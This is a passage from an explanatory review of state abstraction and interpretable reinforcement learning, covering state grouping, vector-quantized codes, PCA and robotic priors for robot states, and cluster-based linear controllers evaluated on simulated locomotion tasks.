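On the grid, the number of groups grows from one to two, three and then four. Suppose the current groups are the right-hand column and everything else. An agent in the third column can enter the rewarded group in one move, while an agent in the first column needs at least three. The two columns therefore have different successor features, and step 3 separates them. The distinctions spread backwards from the reward in this way, without the agent needing to know the best policy.

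This procedure resembles an older method for finding groups that pass the equal-model test, but the older method needs complete tables of rewards and transitions. Lehnert and colleagues use neural networks to make the predictions, so their algorithm can handle images and states that never occur twice. They prove that it finds the fewest groups that still predict the rewards, provided that every prediction error is at most half the corresponding tolerance, which nobody can check in practice. The proof also needs a discount factor below 0.5 in the successor features, though much higher values worked in their simulations.

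The researchers tested the algorithm on a simulated combination lock with three dials, which the agent sees as pictures of handwritten digits. The lock opens when the left and centre dials both show 9. The right dial is broken and spins at random, so the 1,000 combinations should reduce to 100 groups, one for each setting of the other two dials. The algorithm found exactly 100 groups, after the researchers filtered out some spurious ones that were created by prediction errors and contained less than 0.5% of the data. A network that has to reconstruct its input could not have ignored the third digit, because it would need that digit to redraw the picture.

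They then froze the grouping network and reused it on three altered locks, with 20 training runs for each agent. In the first two, the dials moved differently and the winning combination changed. The agent with the frozen groups learned faster than one that started from scratch. An agent that started from a network trained to open the original lock did worst, because it first had to unlearn its old behaviour.

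In the last variant, the left dial was broken instead of the right one, so the frozen groups ignored the right dial even though it now mattered. The agent with these groups still won, by an even larger margin. It learned to set the centre dial to 9 and then kept turning the right dial until the lock opened. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that an agent's groups match the structure of its task.

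The designer chooses the two tolerances, the network and the data, but not the number of groups. If the tolerances are too small, prediction errors separate states that belong together, and if they are too large, different states merge. The algorithm also needs all its data at once, so an agent could not easily update the groups as it explores. A person would describe the lock as having two relevant dials that turn independently, but the algorithm outputs 100 unrelated labels that don't show this structure.

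### Groups learned inside a neural network

A neural network can also form clusters in its own latent space while it trains, through *vector quantization*. The technique comes from the vector-quantized variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), which van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu introduced in 2017 for generating images and sound. An encoder E turns an input x into a vector E(x). The network also stores a *codebook*, a list of K vectors e₁ to e_K called codes. It replaces E(x) with the nearest code, and a decoder D is trained to rebuild the input from that code. All inputs with the same nearest code form a cluster, so the codes divide the latent space into a Voronoi partition, much as k-means centres do, except that training can also move the points by changing the encoder.

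If e is the nearest code, training minimises the loss

‖x − D(e)‖² + ‖sg[E(x)] − e‖² + β‖sg[e] − E(x)‖².

The first term is the error in rebuilding the input. The symbol sg ("stop gradient") means that training treats the bracketed expression as fixed. The second term therefore moves the code towards the encoder's output, like the averaging step in k-means. The third moves the encoder's output towards the code, with a strength β that the designer sets. For example, if E(x) is (1, 2) and the codes are (0, 0) and (1, 1), the second code is nearer, at a distance of 1. With β = 0.25, the last two terms are 1 and 0.25.

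Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Vector Quantized Encoding*, adapted this to agents. They replaced the task of rebuilding the input with that of predicting, from the code alone, which action the current policy considers most likely. States that call for the same action therefore tend to share a code. The total loss is

L = L_RL + λ₁L_code + λ₂L_class,

where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss and L_class is the error in predicting the action. L_code combines the last two terms of the VQ-VAE loss with penalties for codes that are too close together or too large. The designer chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂ and the number of codes. Zhang and colleagues use more codes than there are actions, because a pole that leans slightly to the left and one that leans far to the left both call for a push to the left but differ in what comes next.

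They tried this on CartPole, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The state has four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed. They compared the latent vectors of 2,000 random states. The ordinary agent's vectors were widely scattered, with no clear boundary between "push left" and "push right". The new agent's vectors were tightly packed around a few codes, and some of the eight available codes went unused. However, the loss rewards tight packing, so the packing is not independent evidence that the clusters mean anything.

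The clusters may also have made the agent more robust. When the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.017 to the state, the ordinary agent's average score over 20 episodes fell from 500 to 395. The agent with codes scored 493 without the extra penalties and 494 with them. At 0.02, the scores were 283, 343 and 440, in the same order. Scores varied so much between episodes that the gap between 283 and 343 could be due to chance.

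The clusters in this design belong to a side task, so the policy can still respond to details that the code leaves out. *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering* (2024) connects the clusters to the policy more closely. Its network reduces the dimensionality of the state's features, looks up the nearest code, and adds that code back into the features. The policy can still use the original features, so it can choose different actions in two states with the same code.

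### How coarse should the groups be?

A larger codebook can preserve more distinctions, but the agent needs more data to learn them. *Task-Driven Discrete Representation Learning* (Vuong, 2025) analyses this trade-off for codes used in any prediction task, not only reconstructing the input. With unlimited data, the lowest achievable error never rises as the number of codes M grows, and it approaches zero. With N samples, the bound on the gap between performance on the training data and on new data is proportional to M/√N, so doubling the number of codes requires four times as many samples to keep the same bound.

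Vuong's experiment used a 10 × 10 grid that the agent sees only as noisy images. An encoder was first trained on random exploration, without rewards, to predict whether two images are successive and, if so, which action connects them. A second network then learned to reach a goal using the frozen encoder's output. Vuong compared codebooks of 50, 100 and 500 codes with an encoder that produced continuous coordinates instead. With 3,000 or 10,000 samples, the agents with codes did better. Given enough data, the continuous encoder did best. Even 50 codes, half the number of squares, gave a reasonable map in which neighbouring squares shared a code.

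Vuong's designer has to fix the codebook size before training. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, proposes a rule for changing the resolution along the way. It rests on a bound that splits the error in an agent's values into two parts:

value error ≤ (learning error + abstraction error)/(1 − γ)

The learning error is how much the values would still change with one more round of updates, and the abstraction error is how much the groups distort the task. With γ = 0.95, a learning error of 0.5 and an abstraction error of 0.1 give a bound of 12. Reducing the learning error to 0.1 lowers the bound to 4, but even with no learning error the bound would be 2. Rosas's rule is therefore to start with coarse groups and refine them once the learning error has fallen to about the size of the abstraction error.

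To build the groups, Rosas uses *rate-distortion theory*, the mathematics of compressing data with some loss. The method minimises

I_states + λI_actions + β × distortion.

The first two terms measure how many bits of information the abstract states and abstract actions keep about the originals. The distortion compares pairs of states and actions by their rewards and by where they lead, so it is a graded version of the equal-model test. A larger β gives finer groups, and λ sets how strongly to compress the actions. Memberships are probabilities, as in soft aggregation. Like Ravindran's homomorphisms, the method can match different actions in different states.

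Rosas tested the rule on three small tasks: navigation through four rooms, the Taxi task, and DoorKey, where an agent must fetch a key and open a door. The table shows how much of the original detail remained when the agent's policy first became optimal. A value of 1 means nothing was merged. The overall figure for the adaptive method is the product of its figures for states and actions.

| Task | Exact grouping of states | Exact grouping of states and actions | Adaptive method, overall | States only | Actions only |
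|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 1.0 | 0.952 | 0.318 | 0.368 | 0.864 |
| Taxi | 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.159 | 0.665 | 0.239 |
| DoorKey | 1.0 | 0.201 | 0.133 | 0.373 | 0.357 |

Exact grouping merged no states in any of these tasks, although an optimal policy needed only a fraction of the detail. How the savings divide between states and actions also helps to describe each task. Most of the savings in Four Rooms came from merging states, while most in Taxi came from merging actions, since picking up and dropping off passengers matter in only a few situations.

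In another test, an agent kept a ring of two to seven computers running by rebooting one at a time. Larger rings needed a smaller share of the original detail to reach 99% of full performance. The abstract states carried information about features a person could name, such as the number of failed machines and the pattern of failures among neighbours.

Rosas's groups are still harder to read than a simple list, because a state can belong partly to several groups and the finer groups need not be subdivisions of the coarser ones. Lehnert and colleagues' algorithm only splits groups, so its results form a tree that a person can follow from coarse to fine.

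The method also needs a lot of information in advance. In all the experiments, the program computed the distortion between pairs of states and actions from exactly known transition probabilities and rewards. The designer also sets λ, the schedule for raising β, and the weight of each state. The bound uses the largest distortion of any state, but the experiments switched resolution according to the average, which is much easier to compute. When all states are weighted equally, the largest distortion can be up to N times the average, where N is the number of states, so the average can be small even when a merge is dangerous, as in the collision example.

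## What happens when a robot learns from fewer coordinates?

A robot that learns from a few coordinates instead of its full state often learns faster, but it can't respond to anything the coordinates leave out. The simplest way to compute such coordinates is *principal component analysis* (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the recorded states vary most. Later methods also use the rewards or physical facts, for example that objects don't jump from place to place. Some of these methods recover a robot's position or a pendulum's angle quite well, but they seldom represent it as a single readable number.

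### PCA on robot states

PCA on a robot's states has five steps:

1. Record many states while the robot moves, for example while a person demonstrates a task.
2. Subtract each variable's average, so that 0 means average. Designers usually also divide by the standard deviation, so that 1 means one standard deviation above average. Otherwise the units would determine which variables count most, as in k-means.
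3. Find the direction in which the states vary most, which is the first *principal component*. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Mathematically, the components are the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component.
4. Keep the first k components and discard the rest.
5. Convert every new state x into k numbers, z = Wᵀx, where the columns of W are the components. The agent learns and acts using z alone.

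Suppose a robot joint has sensors for its angle, its speed and the temperature of its motor. In the recorded data, angle and speed have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and −0.58 with temperature. In standardized units, the first component is then

0.6 × angle + 0.6 × speed − 0.53 × temperature,

which accounts for 77% of the variance. A reading of 1.2 can come from an angle of 2 with the other two at 0, or from an angle of 1 and a speed of 1. It can also come from a cold motor, with a temperature of about −2.3 and everything else average. The single number is shorter to state than three, but it doesn't tell a person what the robot is doing. It doesn't tell the agent either, so the agent has to act the same way in all three situations.

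The second component is 0.37 × angle + 0.37 × speed + 0.85 × temperature. Keeping it too raises the retained variance to 93% and distinguishes the cold motor from the other two cases. But those two still look identical, because both components give angle and speed equal weight. Only the third component, 0.71 × angle − 0.71 × speed, separates a joint that is far out from one that is less far out but moving fast. It accounts for 7% of the variance, so a designer would drop it first, even if the robot needs that distinction to brake in time.

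### Learning in the reduced space

Curran, Brys and colleagues (2015) wrote *Using PCA to Efficiently Represent State Spaces* with robots like the PR2 in mind. Each of its two arms has seven joints, and controlling the position, velocity and acceleration of each joint takes 21 numbers per arm. But they tested their method only on a version of the video game Super Mario Bros.

Their agent's state had nine dimensions, including whether Mario could jump, which way he was moving, where there were enemies nearby, and the position of the closest enemy. These allow about 3 × 10¹⁰ states. The researchers applied PCA to demonstrations of the game, then trained agents on different numbers of components and averaged the results over 100 runs. With only one or two components, the agent quickly settled on a bad policy. With four, it learned faster and scored higher than an agent with all nine dimensions.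 Agents with more than five performed about as well as the one with the full state.

The advantage of four components depends on limited training. Curran and colleagues point out that with unlimited training time, an agent with the full state would do better because it can use the information that PCA discards. They caution that even their good reduced agents might prove suboptimal after more than 5,000 episodes.

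The first few components mostly described jumping, being on the ground and the direction of movement, which change constantly during play. The variables for enemies right next to Mario appeared only in the last few components. Curran and colleagues argue that these variables matter only when several enemies are close at once, since another variable records the position of the closest one. But dying subtracts 512 points and a coin adds only 16, so a rare situation can matter a great deal, as in the collision example.

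Curran (2016), in *Robust Learning from Demonstration Techniques and Tools*, describes a way to recover the lost performance. The agent first learns in a few dimensions, then transfers what it has learned to a space with one more, repeating this until it uses the full state. Curran tested this on Mountain Car 3D, a simulated task in which a weak car must build momentum to climb out of a valley. Learning only in the reduced space was faster than ordinary Q-learning but ended slightly below the optimum. Adding dimensions one at a time reached the optimum quickly, even when the demonstrations were poor. That matters for Curran's goal of helping people with severe motor disabilities teach assistive robots, but the tests on robot control were only planned.

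The reduction speeds up training in this approach, but the final policy depends on every dimension again, so people don't get a simpler description to read.

### Variation is not relevance

PCA does not use rewards to choose coordinates. If a robot's camera faces a window, passing traffic may change more pixels than the small part the robot has to pick up, and PCA will favour the traffic. Curran and colleagues acknowledge that a variable can vary a lot and still be unnecessary for learning.

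The results also depend on whose behaviour produced the data. An untrained robot rarely reaches the situations that matter, so components computed from its experience may leave out what a skilled robot would need. But a robot can't become skilled without a good description of its state. Parisi, Ramstedt and Peters (2017), in *Goal-Driven Dimensionality Reduction for Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this circularity by updating the components and the policy together. Each round has four steps:

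1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
2. Give each recorded step the weight exp(δ/η), where δ measures how much better the step turned out than expected. It equals the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, minus the estimated value of the current one.
3. Compute the principal components of the weighted data.
4. Fit a new policy to the reduced states, using the same weights.

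The algorithm calculates η, which sets how sharply the weights differ. With η = 1, a step with δ = 2 gets a weight of 7.4 and a step with δ = −2 gets 0.14, so the components mostly reflect the steps that went well. Using the immediate reward instead of δ would undervalue steps that lead to reward only later. The designer sets the share of the variance that the components must explain, which was 99% in these experiments, and this determines the number of components.

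In the first test, an agent sees a 21 × 21 pixel image and has to carry a coin to a goal through a gap in a moving wall. Parisi and colleagues first computed the components in advance, from 500,000 steps by a random policy. That policy mostly bumped into walls, and the agent trained on the resulting 256 features did poorly. Recomputing ordinary PCA during training produced good policies, and adding the weights made them better and more stable. A standard deep learning agent learned to wait next to the coin without taking it. The penalty at each step was the agent's distance from the coin, or from the goal once it had the coin, so picking up the coin made the penalty jump.

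The second test was a simulated game of tetherball, in which a robot hits a ball that hangs from a pole. Twenty variables describe each situation, but some are redundant; for example, the positions of the robot's joints determine where its paddle is. Both weighted and ordinary PCA reduced the twenty to about eight. The robot returned 85% of balls with weighted PCA and 75% with ordinary PCA, so the choice of coordinates mattered as well as the number. Applying PCA in advance kept 18 dimensions and didn't help.

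Weighting by success also gives low weights to steps that lead to an unexpected crash, so a variable that matters only just before a crash may have little influence on the components. These tests don't measure this possible drawback. The weighting also doesn't make the components easier to interpret, since each can still mix many variables.

### Coordinates shaped by physics

Another approach is to train the coordinates to behave like physical quantities. Jonschkowski and Brock (2014), in *State Representation Learning in Robotics*, do this using assumptions about the physical world that they call *robotic priors*. Their algorithm receives only images, actions and rewards, not the robot's position, and searches for the coordinates that best fit those assumptions.

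One of the five priors is simplicity, which the researchers impose by allowing only a few coordinates. Jonschkowski (2018), in the thesis *Learning Robotic Perception Through Prior Knowledge*, turns the other four into penalties that are averaged over the recorded data during training. In the table, s₁ and s₂ are the learned coordinates at two different moments, and Δs is their change after one step.

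| Prior | Assumption | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal coherence | Relevant things change gradually | ‖Δs‖² |
| Proportionality | The same action causes the same amount of change | (‖Δs₂‖ − ‖Δs₁‖)², if the actions match |
| Repeatability | The same action in similar situations causes the same change | exp(−‖s₂ − s₁‖²) × ‖Δs₂ − Δs₁‖², if the actions match |
| Causality | Situations in which the same action earns different rewards must differ | exp(−‖s₂ − s₁‖²), if the actions match but the rewards differ |

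If every image had the same coordinates, the first three penalties would all be zero. The causality penalty rules out this useless solution because it is 1 for two states with identical coordinates, but only about 0.02 for two that are a distance of 2 apart. The assumptions don't always hold, such as when a robot drives into a wall and stays where it is, which violates proportionality. Jonschkowski's method allows such exceptions because it minimises a weighted sum of the penalties and doesn't require any of them to be zero.

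Jonschkowski tested this on a simulated robot in a square room with coloured walls. The robot took 5,000 random actions, and the algorithm learned to reduce each image from 768 numbers to two coordinates. When plotted, the states formed a square, with two perpendicular axes that corresponded to the robot's position in the room. This worked with a camera on the robot and with an overhead camera, although the overhead view gave a blurrier result.

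In a harder version, the robot could also turn, and irrelevant shapes moved on the walls and floor. With five learned coordinates, it reached the goal in about seven steps on average, one more than a robot that knew its true position and orientation. The first five principal components helped too, but less, because they also described the moving shapes. A robot that learned directly from the pixels mostly spun in place or stood still. Jonschkowski later repeated the navigation task on a physical robot.

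The learned coordinates also worked for three other tasks in the same room, with rewards in different places. If they had described only the distance and direction to the original goal, they would probably have been much less useful for the new tasks. This supports the idea that the algorithm had found the robot's position.

### Do the coordinates match position or angle?

Jonschkowski notes that the learned axes can be rotated or flipped from one experiment to the next. A 45-degree rotation is much like replacing x and y with x + y and x − y in the hallway example. A person would therefore have to compare the map with known positions to read either coordinate.

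Another problem is that an angle may be spread across two learned coordinates. In one of Jonschkowski's tasks, an agent controls the speed of a red toy car on a closed track. The two learned coordinates formed a circle, and each point on it matched a position of the car. A single number from 0 to 1 could also describe the position, but it would jump from 1 to 0 at the finish line, which conflicts with temporal coherence. On an ideal circle of radius 1, a horizontal coordinate of 0.5 could mean 60 degrees or 300 degrees, so a person needs both coordinates to know where the car is.

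When Jonschkowski allowed five coordinates, the algorithm also represented the irrelevant green car. At the same chosen speed, the red car sometimes left the track and sometimes stayed on, partly because of random variation. The green car's position happened to help distinguish these cases, so the causality prior favoured including it. Something can therefore appear in the learned coordinates without mattering to the task. In the square room, by contrast, the algorithm used only two of the five available dimensions.

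*PVEs* (Jonschkowski, Hafner and colleagues, 2017) separates position from velocity. Its network computes position coordinates from each image, and the method estimates velocity from the difference between two successive positions. For a simulated pendulum, the positions formed a circle that matched its swing. For a cart with a pole on top, they formed a tube, with the cart's position varying along its length and the pole's angle varying around it. These shapes are easy to interpret for someone who already knows the task, but the researchers had to plot the coordinates and colour them by reward to see the match.

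Lesort, Seurin and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised state representation learning with robotic priors*, measured the match instead of judging it by eye. They trained a network to describe the hand position of a simulated Baxter robot with three coordinates, using images from its head camera. For each image, they found the images with the most similar coordinates (its neighbours) and calculated how far apart the true hand positions were. The table shows the average squared distance, so lower is better. The first column uses the true positions to find the neighbours, which gives the best possible score. An *autoencoder* is a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it.

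| What changed in the images | True positions | Network trained on true positions | Autoencoder | Original priors | Priors plus reference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small objects moved around | 0.024 | 0.030 | 0.099 | 0.079 | 0.053 |
| The other arm had a new pose in each recording | 0.035 | 0.071 | 0.148 | 0.280 | 0.078 |
| Colours changed between recordings | 0.022 | 0.040 | 0.267 | not reported | 0.196 |

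The original priors did worse than the autoencoder in the second test, where the other arm stayed still during each recording but changed pose between recordings. The learned states split into 26 clusters, one for each recording. Someone who saw only the clusters might mistake them for 26 kinds of situation, when they mainly showed which recording an image came from. None of the priors pulled together similar hand positions from different recordings.

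Lesort and colleagues fixed this by adding a *reference point*, a known hand position that must have the same coordinates in every recording. This made the result almost as good as training on the true positions, but it requires a signal when the hand is there. The reference point didn't solve the third test, where the colours of the table and objects also changed. There, the images with the most similar coordinates often looked alike, but the overall map was disordered and mixed up states with different rewards. So a few well-matched examples are not enough to show that the coordinates are reliable.

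Botteghi, Alaa and colleagues (2021), in *Low Dimensional State Representation Learning with Robotics Priors in Continuous Action Spaces*, adapted the priors to robots that can choose any speed. The original version compares only identical actions, which rarely occur when speeds vary continuously. The new one gives more weight to pairs of similar actions and allows larger changes in the coordinates after larger actions. To compare the five learned coordinates with a simulated robot's true position, the researchers plotted the coordinates' first two principal components. The resulting map was smoother and closer to the true layout than those from earlier priors, while an autoencoder with 20 coordinates gave the least interpretable map. The researchers judged the plots themselves and did not test whether other people could understand them. Agents that used the new coordinates also reached their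 targets more often in simulation, and the trained system ran on a physical robot without retraining.

*Unsupervised Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes other priors for particular needs, including one that separates the states of different tasks and some that use rewards to determine which states should be close together. Each added prior requires someone to decide what the coordinates should be like. *Integrating Contrastive Learning with Dynamic Models for Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2022) criticises the approach for often relying on expert knowledge, which limits how well the coordinates generalise across tasks. For example, the priors that had worked for Jonschkowski, Hafner and colleagues on the pendulum and the cart weren't enough for a simulated game of catching a ball in a cup. They added another, which favoured objects whose acceleration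 follows the robot's actions, but the results were still preliminary.

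## Can a few clusters and simple rules control a simulated robot?

A few clusters and simple rules are enough to control a simulated robot in many standard test tasks. Researchers have made simulated robots hop, run and walk with ten or fewer clusters, each with one simple rule for moving. The most readable policies of this kind usually earn less reward than a neural network, and some tasks need far more clusters than a person could check. Some researchers train such a policy by trial and error from the start, while others copy it from a network that has already learned the task.

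### One linear controller per cluster

A robot's motors usually accept any command within a range. If every state in a cluster called for exactly the same command, the robot would move in jerks as it crossed from one cluster to the next. Akrour, Veiga and colleagues (2018), in *Regularizing Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction*, therefore gave each cluster a *linear controller*, which computes each command as a weighted sum of the numbers in the state plus a constant. A knee controller might be

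torque = −2 × angle − 0.5 × speed + 0.1.

At an angle of 0.3 and a speed of 0.4, the torque is −0.6 − 0.2 + 0.1 = −0.7. Akrour and colleagues define a cluster as a set of states in which one such controller is nearly optimal.

This definition is circular, because nobody knows the best controllers before the clusters exist, or the best clusters before the controllers exist. The researchers get around this by enlarging the action space. At each step, the agent chooses a pair {a, c}, where a is an ordinary action and c is a cluster label from 1 to K. The rewards and the next state depend only on a, so the label has no effect on the robot. The policy has two factors:

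π({a, c} | s) = π_part(c | s) × π_c(a | s)

The partition π_part is a neural network that gives each label a probability, and π_c is cluster c's linear controller plus random noise for exploration. Suppose the network gives label 1 a probability of 80% in some state, the agent draws that label, and the noisy action turns out better than expected. Training then makes label 1 more likely in similar states and moves controller 1 towards the action that worked. A standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), can therefore improve the clusters and the controllers together. As exploration declines, the network settles on one label for each state.

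Learning the clusters and their controllers together is harder than training an ordinary policy of the same size. If all the controllers started out identical, the choice of cluster would not affect the reward, so Akrour and colleagues spread the controllers' starting constants over the range of possible actions. They also reduce exploration slowly, because a poor early partition can produce a cluster that no linear controller could handle.

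They tested the method on five simulated benchmark tasks, with seven runs each. With half as many controllers as the robot has motors, the method matched a neural network trained with PPO on most tasks. For Ant, a four-legged robot with eight motors, that means four controllers. Hopper, a one-legged robot, needed at least six. Too many controllers usually slowed learning, possibly because each had less data to learn from.

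A harder test used a simulated Allegro hand, which had to spin a cylinder with its thumb and index finger. The state was eight joint positions and the average force on each of the two fingers. Two linear controllers learned to turn the cylinder well, but the performance gap between them and the neural network was wider than on the benchmarks.

Each controller is short enough to read, but a neural network still decides which one applies. A person who knows the formula for cluster 3 can't tell when the robot will use it. Akrour and colleagues acknowledge that fully understanding the behaviour would require more insight into how the network divides up the states. They mainly aimed to limit the behaviour's complexity, and the number of controllers a task needs is a rough measure of that complexity.

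### "If close to this pose, do this"

Two of the same researchers later made the partition readable as well. In *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020) describe a policy as a short list of rules such as "if the state is close to this prototype, do this action". They compare it to a published solution for a Rubik's cube, where a person looks up the current pattern and makes the move listed beside it. Each prototype is a state that the robot visited during training, so a person can view it as a picture of the robot's body.

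"Close" is a matter of degree. Each prototype sᵢ has an action aᵢ and a weight cᵢ, and its influence in state s is

wᵢ(s) = cᵢ × exp(−τ‖s − sᵢ‖²),

where τ is a fixed number that sets how quickly influence fades with distance. The prototype's share of the decision, or *membership*, is

ψᵢ(s) = wᵢ(s) / (1 + Σ wⱼ(s)),

where the sum runs over all the prototypes. The robot's average action is Σ ψᵢ(s) aᵢ, with some random noise added during training. The 1 in the denominator stands for a *default action* of zero, whose influence never changes.

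Suppose τ = 1, and two prototypes have weights of 10 and actions of +1 and −1. For a state at squared distances of 0.1 and 2 from them, the influences are 9.05 and 1.35. The memberships are then 79% and 12%, which leaves 9% for the default. The robot's action is 0.79 − 0.12 = 0.67. The rule "if close to prototype 1, do +1" is only approximately right, because the robot blends the listed actions.

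For a state at squared distances of 8 and 9, the shares without a default action would be 73% and 27%, as if the state were familiar, and small changes in distance would change them a lot. With a default action, the default's share is more than 99%, so a person can see when the robot is in a situation that its rules don't cover. But the default isn't a safety measure, since a walking robot that applies no torque will probably fall.

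### Swapping prototypes

Gradient methods adjust numbers in small steps, so they can't choose prototypes from a list of visited states. Akrour, Tateo and Peters alternate between two kinds of update. Before each update, the robot runs its current policy, and a neural network estimates how much better or worse each action was than the policy's average. The finished policy doesn't use this network.

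- *Gradient rounds.* The algorithm adjusts the actions, the weights and the amount of random noise to increase the expected reward.
- *Swapping rounds.* A random search tries to replace some prototypes with recently visited states. It tends to remove prototypes that have little influence and to propose states that are far from all the current ones. If a swap succeeds, gradient steps then adjust only the actions and the noise. The algorithm also deletes prototypes that the policy hardly uses.

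In both kinds of round, the new policy must stay close to the previous one and keep a minimum of randomness, so that the robot continues to explore while its prototypes are still poor.

The search scores each proposed list of prototypes using every state the robot visited. For each state, it takes the closeness exp(−τ‖s − sᵢ‖²) to the nearest prototype and subtracts the average closeness to the three nearest. If the three closeness values are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.05, the score is 0.9 − 0.35 = 0.55. If a second prototype sits next to the first, making the values 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05, the score drops to 0.28. The best lists therefore spread the prototypes across the states the robot visits.

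This score ignores rewards. The researchers also tried choosing prototypes by their estimated benefit to the policy, but spreading them out worked better. As with k-means, a rare state contributes little to the average, so it may not get a prototype even if it needs its own action, like the obstacle in the collision example.

### Ten clusters against a neural network

Akrour, Tateo and Peters tested the method on seven tasks, with 25 runs for each setting. They used 5, 10 or 20 clusters for three easier tasks, and 10, 20 or 40 for four walking and running tasks in the PyBullet simulator. They compared the results with those of neural networks trained by PPO and by a related algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO).

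| Robot | Result |
|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | Walks consistently with 10 clusters; far ahead of both networks with 40 |
| Hopper (one leg) | Competitive with the networks with 20 clusters |
| HalfCheetah (two legs, runs in a plane) | Learns a gait with 10 clusters; slightly ahead of PPO and close to TRPO with 40 |
| Walker2D (two legs, walks in a plane) | Keeps its balance but doesn't walk, even with 40 clusters |

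The Ant policy with ten clusters has 378 adjustable numbers, compared with 6,544 for the neural network. Ant's state has 28 numbers and its action has 8, so each cluster needs 28 numbers for its prototype, 8 for its action and 1 for its weight. That makes 370 for the ten clusters, and the remaining 8 set the noise. Most of these numbers describe body poses, so a person can look at the poses instead of reading the numbers. A single linear controller is even smaller, with 232 numbers, but it performed much worse on the walking and running tasks.

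The researchers don't think that Walker2D failed because its state has too many numbers, since Ant's has more. They offer no other explanation.

With the largest number of clusters in each task, the method beat PPO on five of the seven tasks and TRPO on two. But 20 or 40 prototypes are much harder to inspect than 5 or 10. With the fewest clusters, which the researchers prefer for readability, the method did worse than both neural networks on every task. On Ant, the robot could walk with ten clusters, but it did not perform as well as it did with the networks.

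### Reading a hop

To see what a cluster does, the researchers put the simulated robot in the prototype's pose and applied the cluster's action for five time steps. They found these short animations more useful than still images. They also plotted how strongly each cluster was active as the robot moved.

Hopper's movement turned out to repeat a cycle of three clusters:

1. One cluster propels the robot upwards in a short burst.
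2. Another rotates the ankle so that the foot is parallel to the floor.
3. A third handles the landing. It stays active the longest, because the robot spends most of its time in the air.

HalfCheetah's cycle used four clusters. The rear leg pushes off, then the front leg. The front leg then extends for landing, followed by the rear leg. In both cases, a person can follow the gait as a sequence of poses and actions.

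These readings required some work by hand. The Hopper policy had ten clusters, and the researchers selected the three by looking for clusters that were highly active or overlapped little with others, which they describe as manually pruning redundant clusters. When they trained policies with so few clusters from the start, the robots could at best keep their balance, so the extra clusters seem to help during learning even if the finished gait hardly uses them. The three-step cycle is an edited version of the policy, and the main results don't show how well the robot hops without the other seven clusters.

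### Prototypes that no robot could imitate

Choosing prototypes from visited states makes the algorithm much more complicated. Akrour, Tateo and Peters tested whether this was worthwhile by building a simpler version of the same policy, in which gradient steps could move each prototype to any point, not just a visited state. They trained it with PPO and TRPO on the four PyBullet robots, with 24 runs for each setting.

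At first, none of these policies learned a successful gait. On HalfCheetah, the PPO version still had a higher average reward than the original method, so a good score didn't mean the robot could run. The researchers then required the policies to stay random for longer, as in their original method, which gave the algorithms time to find suitable prototypes before refining the actions. On every robot, at least one of the two algorithms then beat the original method, and on one robot both did.

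The better scores came with worse explanations. In the HalfCheetah policy that the researchers examined most closely, some prototypes showed states the robot could never be in, with its limbs passing through its body or its body at unnatural angles. The animations also looked nothing like the robot's actual movement, so the researchers couldn't break the gait down into steps as they had before.

The blending formula suggests why this happens. Suppose a joint's angle always stays between 0 and 1, and the policy has prototypes at −2 and 3 with actions of −5 and +5. Every state the robot visits lies between the two prototypes, so it always performs a mixture of their actions. The mixture can control the robot very well, even though neither rule describes anything the robot does. Training rewards only the mixture, so the individual prototypes don't have to be meaningful.

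This is good evidence that a small number of clusters doesn't by itself make a policy readable, because both versions had the same structure and similar sizes. It's weaker evidence that visited states are enough, because the researchers judged the images and videos themselves, knowing which method had produced them. A project summary from the German high-performance computing network HKHLR, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, is more cautious than the published conclusions. It describes the work as still far from a completely interpretable approach and notes that searching for prototypes takes a lot of computation.

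### Eight controllers and a readable switch

Later researchers returned to linear controllers but required the robot to use only one at a time. Wabartha and Pineau (2024), in *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies*, start from the fact that many ordinary neural networks are already made of linear pieces. But even a small network used about 950 different linear functions in a run of 1,000 steps, so a person would have to read a new formula at almost every step.

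Wabartha and Pineau's policy has a fixed number of linear controllers and a neural network that chooses among them. On a set of simulated control tasks, it achieved a typical normalized score of 0.81 with 8 controllers and 0.85 with 64, while a standard neural network scored 0.87. With 8 controllers, it came within 3% of the standard network on 57% of the tasks. A simulated cheetah ran by cycling through its controllers in a regular order. In one maze, a four-legged robot alternated between two controllers to walk straight and between two others to turn. Because a neural network chooses the controller, Wabartha and Pineau don't claim that the policy as a whole is interpretable.

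Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2024), in *SMoSE*, replace that network with another set of linear formulas. Each of eight controllers has a score, a weighted sum of the state's numbers, and the highest-scoring controller acts. On Walker2d, this earned an average of 4,224, close to the 4,358 of a network with about 73,000 parameters. The gap was wider on HalfCheetah (7,310 against 11,810) and Ant (3,245 against 5,255).

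Vincze and colleagues report that their method greatly outperforms the 40-cluster policy of Akrour, Tateo and Peters, but the scores aren't directly comparable. They estimated the older scores from published plots of tests in PyBullet, where the robots are heavier and the tasks generally harder than in MuJoCo, the simulator they used. Their table also gives the older method the same score on Ant and HalfCheetah, which looks like a copying error. Their Walker2d result does suggest that a readable policy can learn to walk on two legs without copying a network, at least in the easier simulator.

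Even a completely linear policy can be hard to interpret. In Reacher, one of Vincze and colleagues' tasks, an arm with two joints has to touch a target. Suppose the target's vertical coordinate is 0.1 and the fingertip is 0.1 directly below it. In the simplified formulas they print, controller 4 scores 4.1 × 0.1 + 6.0 × 0.1 = 1.01, and controller 3 scores 3.9 × 0.1 + 5.8 × 0.1 = 0.97. Controller 4 wins by only 0.04, so the small terms left out of the printed formulas could change the result.

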